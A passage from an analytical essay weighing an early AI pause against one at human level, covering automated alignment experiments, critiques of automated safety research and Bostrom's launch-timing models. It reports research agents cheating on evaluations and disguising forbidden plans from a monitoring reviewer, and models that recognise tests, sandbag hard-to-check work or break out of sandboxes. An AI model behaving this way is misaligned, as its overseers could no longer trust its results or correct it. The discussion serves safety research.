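The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures improved the model's result on the secret benchmark. Most of the gains also appeared in longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Human experts had proposed fixes for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal for each one after an average of 6.4 hours.

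The 28 experts were at a disadvantage because they had at most eight hours for each idea and couldn't test or revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't present the comparison as a direct contest. They also started 30 new runs from the experts' ideas. Those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, which suggests that human guidance adds little on problems with a clear score.

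A late pause would require a weaker model to help align a stronger one, and the last part of the study comes closest to this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (158 against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Sonnet 5's best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples, while published recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands or more.

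This result is impressive but narrow. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same audit that measured its success. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long training on other tasks. The two models were also close in ability, whereas a superintelligence would be far more capable than the human-level systems that helped to align it.

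Across both experiments, the researchers could check some parts of the work much better than others.

| Part of the work | How researchers could check it |
|---|---|
| Correcting a known failure | Secret benchmarks, automated audits and larger models |
| Obeying the rules of the experiment | Monitors that read the code and the agents' reasoning |
| Finding methods that work on production models | Trials on those models, with mixed results so far |
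| Choosing benchmarks that measure what matters | Human judgement |
| Predicting failures that nobody has seen | No direct test |
| Deciding whether a new model is safe overall | No direct test before it has real power |

Even the second row depends on the agents not trying very hard to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to score well could manipulate the evaluation itself.

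They also expect progress to slow on harder problems. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each training run takes half an hour. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them. Capability research gets feedback sooner, so it could advance faster than safety research even if AI speeds up both.

### Convincing research that is wrong

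The last row of the table matters most, because somebody has to decide when to end the pause. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this decision could go badly wrong even if no model tries to sabotage the research. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is safe, and the next then joins the research team. If one assessment is too optimistic, a misaligned model could help assess its own successor.

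Since developers can't safely test a model by giving it real power, they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or signs inside the model, and judge how informative these are. They then have to combine many findings that may share the same weakness. Suppose three tests would each miss a misaligned model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if half of each test's errors come from a shared mistaken assumption, all three miss it about one time in twenty. Developers who assumed independence would then underestimate the chance of missing a misaligned model by a factor of about 50, even if they had each test's error rate right.

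People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI's mistakes will be harder to catch. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be unlike human errors. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. Agents built on the same model may also share its blind spots. In Chen's experiments, the researcher agents and the monitor that approved their code all ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

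In most sciences, later work eventually exposes errors like these, but here that might happen only after a company had deployed the misaligned system. Carlsmith would reply that automated researchers can first run many experiments on how to check difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues agree that better checking is one of the two main hopes, the other being to train agents on work that people can judge and rely on their good behavior carrying over to work that people can't. They regard both as open problems.

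Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, is discouraging about the starting point. It says models barely seem to try on the tasks that are hardest to check, especially conceptual work and writing, and suggests that training has rewarded them for appearing to succeed. This is an experienced user's impression, and newer models may do better, but it fits the experiments, in which agents did well when they could see from a score whether they were succeeding.

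A late pause might therefore bring rapid progress on known faults but much less on deciding whether to go ahead. An early pause wouldn't remove that difficulty, since human researchers would face the same decision with weaker tools, but they would have more time to read each result.

### Three conditions for stopping in time

The AI researcher David Krueger, who wants development to stop now, compares AI to a runaway train heading towards a cliff in fog. He argues that people can wait for more advanced models before stopping only if they know where the danger begins, can brake before they reach it, and can be sure that nobody will disable the brakes. He doubts that any of these conditions will hold.

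People may not know where the danger begins because smooth trends in benchmark scores don't rule out sudden changes. A better learning method, perhaps one that improved long-term memory, could quickly turn a system that needs constant help into one that people struggle to stop. Developers also tend to test for dangers they can already name, such as help with weapons. Krueger points out that someone who plays a much stronger chess player can expect to lose without knowing which move will beat them.

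Stopping AI development takes time because governments would have to decide to do it, agree on terms and work out how to enforce them. Meanwhile, companies grow richer, more institutions depend on AI, and the number of chips keeps rising. Company leaders who say they would like to slow down may be unable to do so at the critical moment.

Krueger's first condition is stricter than it needs to be. People don't have to know exactly where the danger begins if they stop well before it. But a wider safety margin means stopping at a weaker system, which would be less like the one researchers want to study and less able to help them. A late pause therefore probably can't offer both a wide margin and large benefits.

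In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace answers people who favour a pause, but not yet. One of their reasons for waiting is that the best models will be the most useful during a pause. She replies that nobody can stop at precisely the right moment, and development would continue while governments got organised. Another reason is that the world has only a limited willingness to pause and shouldn't use it up early. Grace thinks a first pause would make a second one easier, because people would have built the machinery for pausing and seen that it could be done.

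Others fear a public backlash if nothing terrible happens during the pause. Grace thinks much of the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it, so a visible success might encourage people to demand more. Some also object that current models aren't dangerous. She answers that some models already seem at least somewhat dangerous, and that waiting until everyone is sure would mean starting very late. She presents these claims as at least as likely as the opposing ones, which shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question.

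The most useful disagreement was over her claim that one pause makes another easier. One commenter doubted that Covid had left the world readier to accept restrictions in the next pandemic, because many people had come to resent the measures, even though scientists had learned a great deal. Others replied that a halt to AI research, unlike lockdowns, would hardly disrupt most people's daily lives, and that future pandemic responses could build on the rapid development of vaccines. Another commenter thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

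Critics also asked what "pause now" meant. A ban on training runs above a certain size, a halt to new data centres and a worldwide stop to frontier research would have very different effects. Grace's essay doesn't specify which kind of pause is meant or when it should end. It works better as a challenge to people who favour a particular pause later but can't say why they would not want it today.

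Some commenters thought she underestimated how quickly governments can act. They pointed to the American export controls of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models. Others answered that the controls affected the use of finished models but left companies free to develop new ones. Such a halt may even reduce safety, since outsiders can no longer examine a company's models while the company keeps improving them. The episode is good evidence that a government can act fast, but weaker evidence that it can stop work toward superintelligence.

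### Why human level may be a hard place to stop

Grace's argument is mostly about the risk of reacting too late. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), Michael Dickens adds that the pause itself would become harder, for four reasons.

Human-level AI would be enormously valuable, so companies would have more to lose by stopping and more money to spend on lobbying against a pause. It could also speed up capability research, probably more than safety research, because capabilities are easier to measure. If one person with a good model could do work that used to take a team of specialists, secret research would be much harder for inspectors to detect.

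Dickens's third reason applies mainly to a company that plans to pause alone. The company would certainly lose profit by pausing, and another developer might cause the catastrophe anyway. Its leaders could persuade themselves that the danger of continuing was small, and Dickens doesn't expect them to judge it fairly under that pressure. Finally, AI that can replace human labour could change society so much that earlier plans no longer fit. A government that intended to act once AI reached human level might by then be dealing with mass unemployment or relying on AI to run its departments.

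His point about secret research is a serious problem for the safety windfall, because a model good enough to do the work of an alignment team would probably also be good enough to do the work of a capability team. A late pause would have to allow alignment research and forbid capability research in the same buildings and on the same chips. An early pause would face a milder version of this problem, since today's agents already do both kinds of work but still need people for much of it.

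Dickens also gives an important argument against his own position. Many people already dislike AI, and they will dislike it far more if it takes their jobs. Anger over unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the money on the other side. He hopes it will, but sees no reason to delay the attempt.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that policy on superintelligence becomes viable and effective only after companies have deployed human-level AI. He expects that voters and politicians will then take drastic proposals seriously, and that experts will have a clearer idea of what lies ahead. He thinks detailed proposals written before then will mostly miss the point.

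But the disruption that gets politicians' attention could also ruin their judgement. Leicht expects job losses to hit well-connected office workers across whole countries, and the reaction could produce crude bans or benefits that no government can afford. Countries without access to the best models might fear falling behind for good, and some might go to war to prevent it. Officials would face so many warnings at once that they might miss the important ones. Leicht wants people to prepare now by softening the effects on employment, widening access to AI and helping governments understand it.

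Leicht expects getting from human-level AI to superintelligence to take years, and says his argument doesn't suit a rapid intelligence explosion. If the automation loop produced a superintelligence within a year, most legislatures would not yet have passed laws in response. His claim that effective policy has to wait is also too strong. The export controls came before human-level AI existed, and they show that governments will restrict models they consider dangerous. But they were an emergency measure, and Leicht could fairly reply that lasting rules need broader support.

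### What could go wrong with an early pause

If an early pause stopped some parts of AI development and not others, it could leave an overhang of unused chips or algorithms. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year. If governments banned larger training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips, the first run after the ban could use 16 times as much computing power as the last one before it. Developers would have skipped the models in between and lost the chance to learn from them. Bostrom also describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody can control them.

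Governments could also reduce the overhang by restricting chip production, although that would be much harder to agree on. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models with them. At the end of the pause, regulators could raise the permitted size of training runs in small steps, so that developers still had to build intermediate-sized models. But regulators would have to keep control when the pressure to resume was greatest.

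A late pause would also create an overhang. Computing power growing at the same rate would only double during a six-month pause, but all the chips could start running human-level AI researchers the day the pause ended, and developers could immediately use any algorithms discovered during it. So overhang is a strong argument against long pauses that don't limit chips and algorithms, and a weaker argument for waiting until human level.

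In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that safety research would suffer during a pause. She expected another "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because nobody had new systems to test them on. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. She thought much of their work was misleading. She accepted that some good work would continue during a pause.

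Developments since 2023 have strengthened her argument against pausing that year. If the world had stopped then, researchers would have had no agents able to run alignment experiments, and no break-ins like those of 2026 to investigate. But the same developments weaken her argument as a case against pausing now. Researchers today have models that recognise tests, cheat on tasks and sometimes break out of sandboxes, and they are far from explaining all of this behaviour. A pause in 2026 would leave them with much to study and some automated help.

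Belrose's critics also argued that the theorists' early failures don't show that experiments on chatbots will succeed, since the theorists were likely to fail at first if alignment is as difficult as they believed. Training a chatbot to behave politely may teach it a role without giving it the intended goals. Other critics complained that she was attacking a temporary halt with no plan behind it, whereas they wanted to use the time to build lasting international rules. She answered that a worldwide agreement was very unlikely, and that one strong enough to work would carry a high risk of tyranny.

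Her argument also has no obvious stopping point, because there will always be a better model to learn from next year, even in the year before superintelligence. Bostrom's four stages provide one, because they imply that the benefit of studying a system eventually runs out. His concern about an early pause is partly political, since people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Calls for a pause could have a similar effect even if governments ignored them, because a few years without a catastrophe would discredit the people who gave the warning.

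### Facts that would favour one side

The choice between pausing now and pausing at human level depends on how much risk each pause would remove and how likely each is to happen. To use invented figures, suppose that launching superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that a one-year pause now would lower it to 16%, and that a one-year pause at human level would lower it to 8%. The late pause removes three times as much risk, so it is the better choice unless it is less than a third as likely to happen as the early one. If Grace is right that an early pause makes a later one easier, people could aim for both. They would have to choose only if pausing early made people less willing to stop again.

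Researchers can begin to measure the size of the windfall by repeating Chen's experiments with each new generation of models and checking whether the agents' methods start to improve production models reliably. If agents also became much better at conceptual work, there would be more reason to wait for human-level systems. If they improved only on tasks that could be scored, the extra research would be least useful for deciding when to go ahead.

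Waiting until human level to pause also looks worse if serious danger arrives sooner. The July break-in did limited damage. A clearer sign would be a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company, which Ajeya Cotra expects agents to be capable of soon. If that happened while models still did ordinary office work badly, a pause at human level would come too late.

Nobody has yet shown how quickly the world could stop developing AI. Neither the export controls nor OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its own training stopped frontier research in general. A rehearsal that included internal development would show how many weeks or months pass between the decision to stop and the stop itself. Supporters of a late pause have to add that time to their safety margin.

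The politics of a pause should become clearer as AI takes over more paid work. If support for limits grows as jobs disappear, Dickens's counterpoint will have proved stronger than his four reasons. If governments instead protect the AI industry because their tax revenue and public services depend on it, a pause at human level will be harder to get than a pause today.

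## How long to wait: the formal models

A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying of disease and old age while it lasts. In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom combines these two effects in a calculation to find the launch date that gives people now alive the longest expected lives. A calculation with the same structure can give a much later date if the goal is instead to save humanity from extinction. With one set of inputs, the launch date is about nine years away for the first goal and 38 for the second.

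### Launching now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, the average person would live another 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07%. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

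If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, expected life after launching is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The break-even risk is so high because the model assumes superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk, and he told a critic that it could be highly misleading to say the model shows such a risk is acceptable. The figure is only the risk above which launching would no longer raise expected lifespan. The calculation also assumes that waiting can't make the launch safer.

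### Waiting for a safer launch

Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk that the launch ends in catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years as safety research advances. If this risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.

If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life has two parts. The first is the time before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years that follow if the person is still alive and the launch succeeds:

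E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The best date comes when a little more waiting stops helping. Once the risk has fallen to p, another year of safety work lowers it by about rp. The same year brings a chance m₀ of dying before the launch. That is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m₀(1 − p). The extra year is also worth living, but as a share of 1,400 years it counts for only m₁. Gain and cost balance when rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p), which gives the risk at which to launch:

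p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

People now alive do best if launch waits until the risk falls to p*. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls exponentially at rate r per year, the wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years, or zero when p₀ is already at or below p*.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Waiting another year then lowers the risk by about five percentage points. But a person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and the launch has even odds of success, so the wait lowers their chance of living to see a successful launch by little more than one point. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 18.6%, and the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about two points. The table gives the results for this and three other rates of progress, all starting from a 50% risk.

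| Yearly fall in risk | p* | Wait | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 700 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,230 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 years |

The formula gives a shorter wait when the risk falls very quickly, because the work of reducing it is soon done, and also when it falls very slowly, because people would die before they saw much benefit from waiting. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once.

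Slow safety research is a reason to launch sooner under this formula, which counts only people now alive. Most of them would be dead by the time the research made the launch safe.

The wait also depends on the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the wait is zero from a starting risk of 5%, eight months from 20% and 15.9 years from 99%. A commenter noticed that one entry in Bostrom's published table is wrong. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

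### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three considerations. The table shows how each changes the wait when the starting risk is 50%. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Yearly fall in risk | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
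| Life after the launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting at 3% means that each year of life counts 3% less than the one before it. The 1,400 years a person can expect after a successful launch are then worth 32.6 years, and the 40 years they can expect without one are worth 18.2. A successful launch therefore multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by about 1.8 instead of 35. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%.

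If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry, since each year of waiting is another year of the worse life. If it is much better, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry. But a better future can shorten the wait only so far, because people can enjoy it only if the launch succeeds. If the risk starts at 50% and progress cuts it by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good future would justify launching only after 3.6 years, when the risk had fallen to 34%.

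The last row accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom therefore makes the value of x years of life proportional to x^0.74, using an exponent typical of studies in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. This makes the waits slightly longer. Nobody has measured how people would value a life of several centuries, so applying the same exponent to one is a guess.

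None of these changes matters much if safety research is fast. When the risk falls by 90% a year, the wait stays between 1.5 and 1.7 years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's two-phase model lets the rate of safety progress vary, to allow for the burst of progress he expects once AGI exists. The first phase lasts until AGI is ready, and the second is a deliberate pause before launch. During the pause, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the following year, 5 or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that. About 30% of the initial risk is gone after 3.6 months and 48% after 1.3 years.

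The next table shows his results for a case in which AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. In the last column, developers can reach AGI sooner if that helps.

| Risk if launched today | Best pause once AGI is ready | Best launch date if AGI can't come sooner | Best launch date if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 5.3 years from now | 0.3 years from now |
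| 20% | 9.4 months | 5.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 99% | 5.7 years | 10.7 years | 10.7 years |

If the risk of catastrophe is 50% or less, the best strategy in the model is to get to AGI immediately and spend the time saved on the period when safety research is most productive. Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from this result. But if the risk is 80% or more, hurrying to AGI no longer brings the best launch date forward. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely can therefore accept the model and still reject the advice to hurry to AGI.

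The lengths of the pauses depend heavily on what Bostrom assumed about the stages. Across his eight scenarios, the best pause is very often exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where one stage ends and the next begins. If the fast stages lasted longer, so would many of the pauses. When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, he advised readers not to dwell on the specific numbers. The more reliable lesson is to wait only while safety research is making fast progress.

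Changes in the death rate during the pause affect its best length less than one might expect. If medicine cut the death rate to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI was ready, the best pause in the 50% case would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If AGI made the world more dangerous and the death rate doubled, the best pause in the 20% case would shrink from 9.4 to 3.6 months, and the pause in the 50% case would stay the same.

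### Launching when the tests look good

Unlike all these versions, Bostrom's last model assumes that the decision-maker doesn't know how risky the launch is. When AGI arrives, its risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, each equally likely. Developers test the system every time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, they can decide whether to launch or keep working.

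Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at comparing fairly safe ones. Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, and doesn't change between tests. If it passes three times, the odds are 64 to 1 that its risk is 20%. If the risk is instead either 10% or 20%, three passes only raise the chance that it is 10% from 50% to 59%.

Tests can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where AGI already exists, they delay the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years away and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety progresses faster in the third stage, they bring the launch forward by about two years at a slightly higher risk. People gain from the tests in every scenario, but by at most 3.6%. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to the tests being few and insensitive.

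The model also assumes that a dangerous system tends to fail safety tests. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well until launch would pass however dangerous it was, and each pass would give the developers unwarranted confidence. Current AI systems already suspect in many tests that they are being evaluated, so this assumption is probably too optimistic.

### Counting humanity's survival

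Philosophers call a standard "person-affecting" if it considers only the interests of people who exist, and "impersonal" if it also counts the people who might live later. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that uses an impersonal aim. Binder ignores individual lifespans and maximises the chance that humanity survives until the launch and through it. If λ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, that chance is e^(−λt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)), and it is highest when the risk of the launch has fallen to

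p* = λ/(λ + r)

This is Bostrom's rule with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of a person's yearly risk of death, and with no deaths after a successful launch. The change matters because the average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity's chance of dying out is presumably far lower. If the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%, and safety research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is below 1%. Starting from 50%, this takes about 38 years.

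| Launch | Humanity survives | Expected life of people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years |
| In 9.4 years | 81% | 910 years |
| In 38 years | 95% | 560 years |

Waiting the extra 28 years or so raises humanity's chance of survival by 14 percentage points but cuts the life expectancy of people now alive by 350 years. About three fifths of them would die before the launch. Both dates rest on the same assumptions about AI's risks, so better evidence about AI wouldn't settle which date is right.

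The later date still depends on the background risk. If human-level AI made the world so dangerous that humanity had a 1% chance of dying out each year, the best wait would fall from 38 to about 17 years. As long as some background risk remains, waiting forever is never best, because humanity would eventually die out anyway.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. If civilisation could last another billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of civilisation, so a delay of a few decades would hardly matter. He doesn't withdraw that argument in his 2026 paper. He had planned to analyse the impersonal case there as well, but set it aside because the paper was getting too long, and says he might never return to it.

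In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones considers the related question of how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends very strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A simpler example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units. If each tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 units, people should accept a one-off risk of up to 28% to become ten times richer and up to 43% to become a hundred times richer. If extra income loses its value faster, so that the first tenfold rise adds 0.9 units and the second only 0.09, the acceptable risks are 13% and 14%, and higher income alone would never justify a large risk. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers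 mortality, because longer lives add whole years instead of more consumption in the same years.

Bostrom's paper also cites one impersonal argument for speed. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protecting against them. Faster growth could then shorten this dangerous period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised near-term risk.

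### How far the nine-year wait can move

Bostrom's simplest timing formula gives a wait of 9.4 years if the starting risk is 50% and progress is 10% a year. Other figures give quite different answers.

| Change to the inputs | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years |
| The death rate stays at today's actual level | About 20 years |
| Medicine halves the death rate he assumes | 15.3 years |
| A successful launch adds only 20 years of life | 19.5 years |
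| People never die after a successful launch | 9.1 years |
| A person with 8 years left to live | None |
| A person with 60 years left to live | 12.7 years |

The second row shows a flaw in the formula. A risk of 1/40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people die every year, when the actual figure is roughly 0.75%, or about 62 million of the world's eight billion people. Most deaths come in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short wait than the formula implies. Twenty years is a little too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but the best wait for them is probably much closer to 20 years than to nine.

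Commenters on LessWrong also objected to the figure of 1,400 years. One said Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million years, and the model would then favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, but not if the model is used to decide how long to wait. Even if nobody ever died after a successful launch, the wait would still be 9.1 years. A much smaller gain in lifespan would double the wait.

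The gain might also go to very few people. If only the 3,000 or so billionaires got the longer lives, as another commenter suggested, average life expectancy would stay close to 40 years. In Bostrom's models, everyone gets the same treatment. He discusses who would prefer an early launch, but leaves who would share in the benefits to other work.

People of different ages have different interests even if everyone gets the treatment. In the example, someone with eight years left to live should want to launch at once, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait more than a decade. Sick and poor people also tend to have less to lose. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean launching sooner.

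He considers the view that people gain little from living much past 70. This would delay the launch considerably, because the old would have little to win and the young would have a normal lifespan to lose. He rejects the view on the grounds that illness and loneliness may be the main reasons people value old age less today, and superintelligence might cure both. Even now, the old seem to want more life than others expect. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

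Nobody knows the starting risk, but in the simplest timing model only its expected value affects how long to wait, unless people learn more in the meantime. Someone who gives equal odds to a 10% risk and a 90% risk should wait as long as someone who is sure the risk is 50%. Uncertainty about safety research has a larger effect. If the research is equally likely to achieve nothing or to remove 10% of the risk a year, the best fixed date is 5.6 years away, when the average risk is still 39%. In practice, people would find out during those years whether the research was working, so it would be foolish to fix the date in advance.

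The formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One commenter argued that a small group might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the break-even risk in the choice between now and never would be 49% instead of 97%. But Bostrom also suggests that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and people could then tolerate a higher risk of misalignment.

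Finally, the formula assumes that one decision-maker controls the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody does, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A single decision-maker following the formula would eventually launch as long as safety research kept working, because the launch comes when risk falls to a certain level, and each year brings that level closer. One commenter had worried that the model might give a three-year wait today and another three-year wait next year, so that the launch never came. Bostrom thinks repeated delay could still happen for human reasons. If those in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group might find its own reasons to put off the launch.

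### Whether only living people should count

The most common objection on LessWrong was to the person-affecting standard itself. Bostrom said in the discussion that he wouldn't argue that the standard is correct. He sees it as one possible part of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some influence, and thinks it is useful to work out what each implies. One critic still objected that if earlier generations had reasoned by that standard, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

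The critic also complained that the paper often treats the standard as more than one consideration among several. For example, Bostrom concludes that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, without adding that this holds only from the point of view of people now alive. Bostrom pointed to the title, which includes the words "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". The critic is more convincing here, since a reader could easily take the surgery comparison as general advice.

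They also disagreed about what governments actually do. The critic mentioned climate policy, which is planned decades ahead, and rules for nuclear waste, which are meant to cover centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave future citizens large debts. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. This evidence suggests most people give future generations some weight, but much less than themselves and their families.

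Even a modest concern for posterity changes the results. One commenter reran Bostrom's timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%, and people now alive would expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120. The difference, 112 years, is more than most people live today. If they gave up half their expected lifespan, the wait was at least 28 years in every case.

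Jan Kulveit objected that people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes, but said that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he hadn't done. But a living person can hold that wish as strongly as the wish for a longer life, so leaving it out makes the case for haste look stronger than it is, even by a person-affecting standard.

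Another commenter tested the 97% figure against a bargain that would give 3% of people another 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would be the same as after a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, yet almost everybody would find the bargain monstrous. The launch is arguably worse, since the bargain is sure to leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. Both points are fair, but they imply that expected lifespan can't settle the question by itself.

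### Consent and the benefits of waiting

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, whom Bostrom has strongly influenced, calls the silence on consent in Bostrom's paper shocking. He thinks most people would immediately refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Imposing that trade on them on the ground that they don't understand their own interests would, he says, be an extreme form of paternalism. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban.

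On LessWrong, Bostrom said that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision regardless of who has the right to make it, just as a surgeon's figures can inform a patient. He also doubts that the real decision will come from a fully legitimate process. Neither reply means that a company may impose the risk. A majority vote would also be a problem, because the old and the young have different interests, and whichever group was larger could impose a date on the other.

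Others have questioned whether people need superintelligence to live longer. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, Yudkowsky mentions gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical purposes. He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He argues that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain.

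Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or brain preservation would justify a longer wait. He thinks existing methods may preserve brains well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for them, and longevity research has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although he admits it could change the answer considerably. Halving the death rate would lengthen the wait in the example by about six years, so the chance of achieving that deserves as much attention as the rate of safety progress.

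Yudkowsky and Soares object more fundamentally that a rushed launch would produce a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill the same sick and dying people the rush was meant to save. Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false choice, because people could take the time to build it properly and have the benefits later. He adds that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in such danger.

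This is a good reply to the choice between launching now and never launching, but Bostrom's timing models already allow for waiting. They even support Yudkowsky and Soares if the risk is as high as the two believe. Under Bostrom's simplest timing formula, an immediate launch is never best at a starting risk of 99%. The best wait is 15.9 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 35.5 years if it falls by 1%, and if safety research achieves nothing, it is best never to launch. At a starting risk of 95%, it is best to launch at once if safety research achieves nothing. When safety research makes little or no progress, the answer depends on whether the risk is 95% or 99%, a difference no existing method can measure.

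## How competition changes the choice

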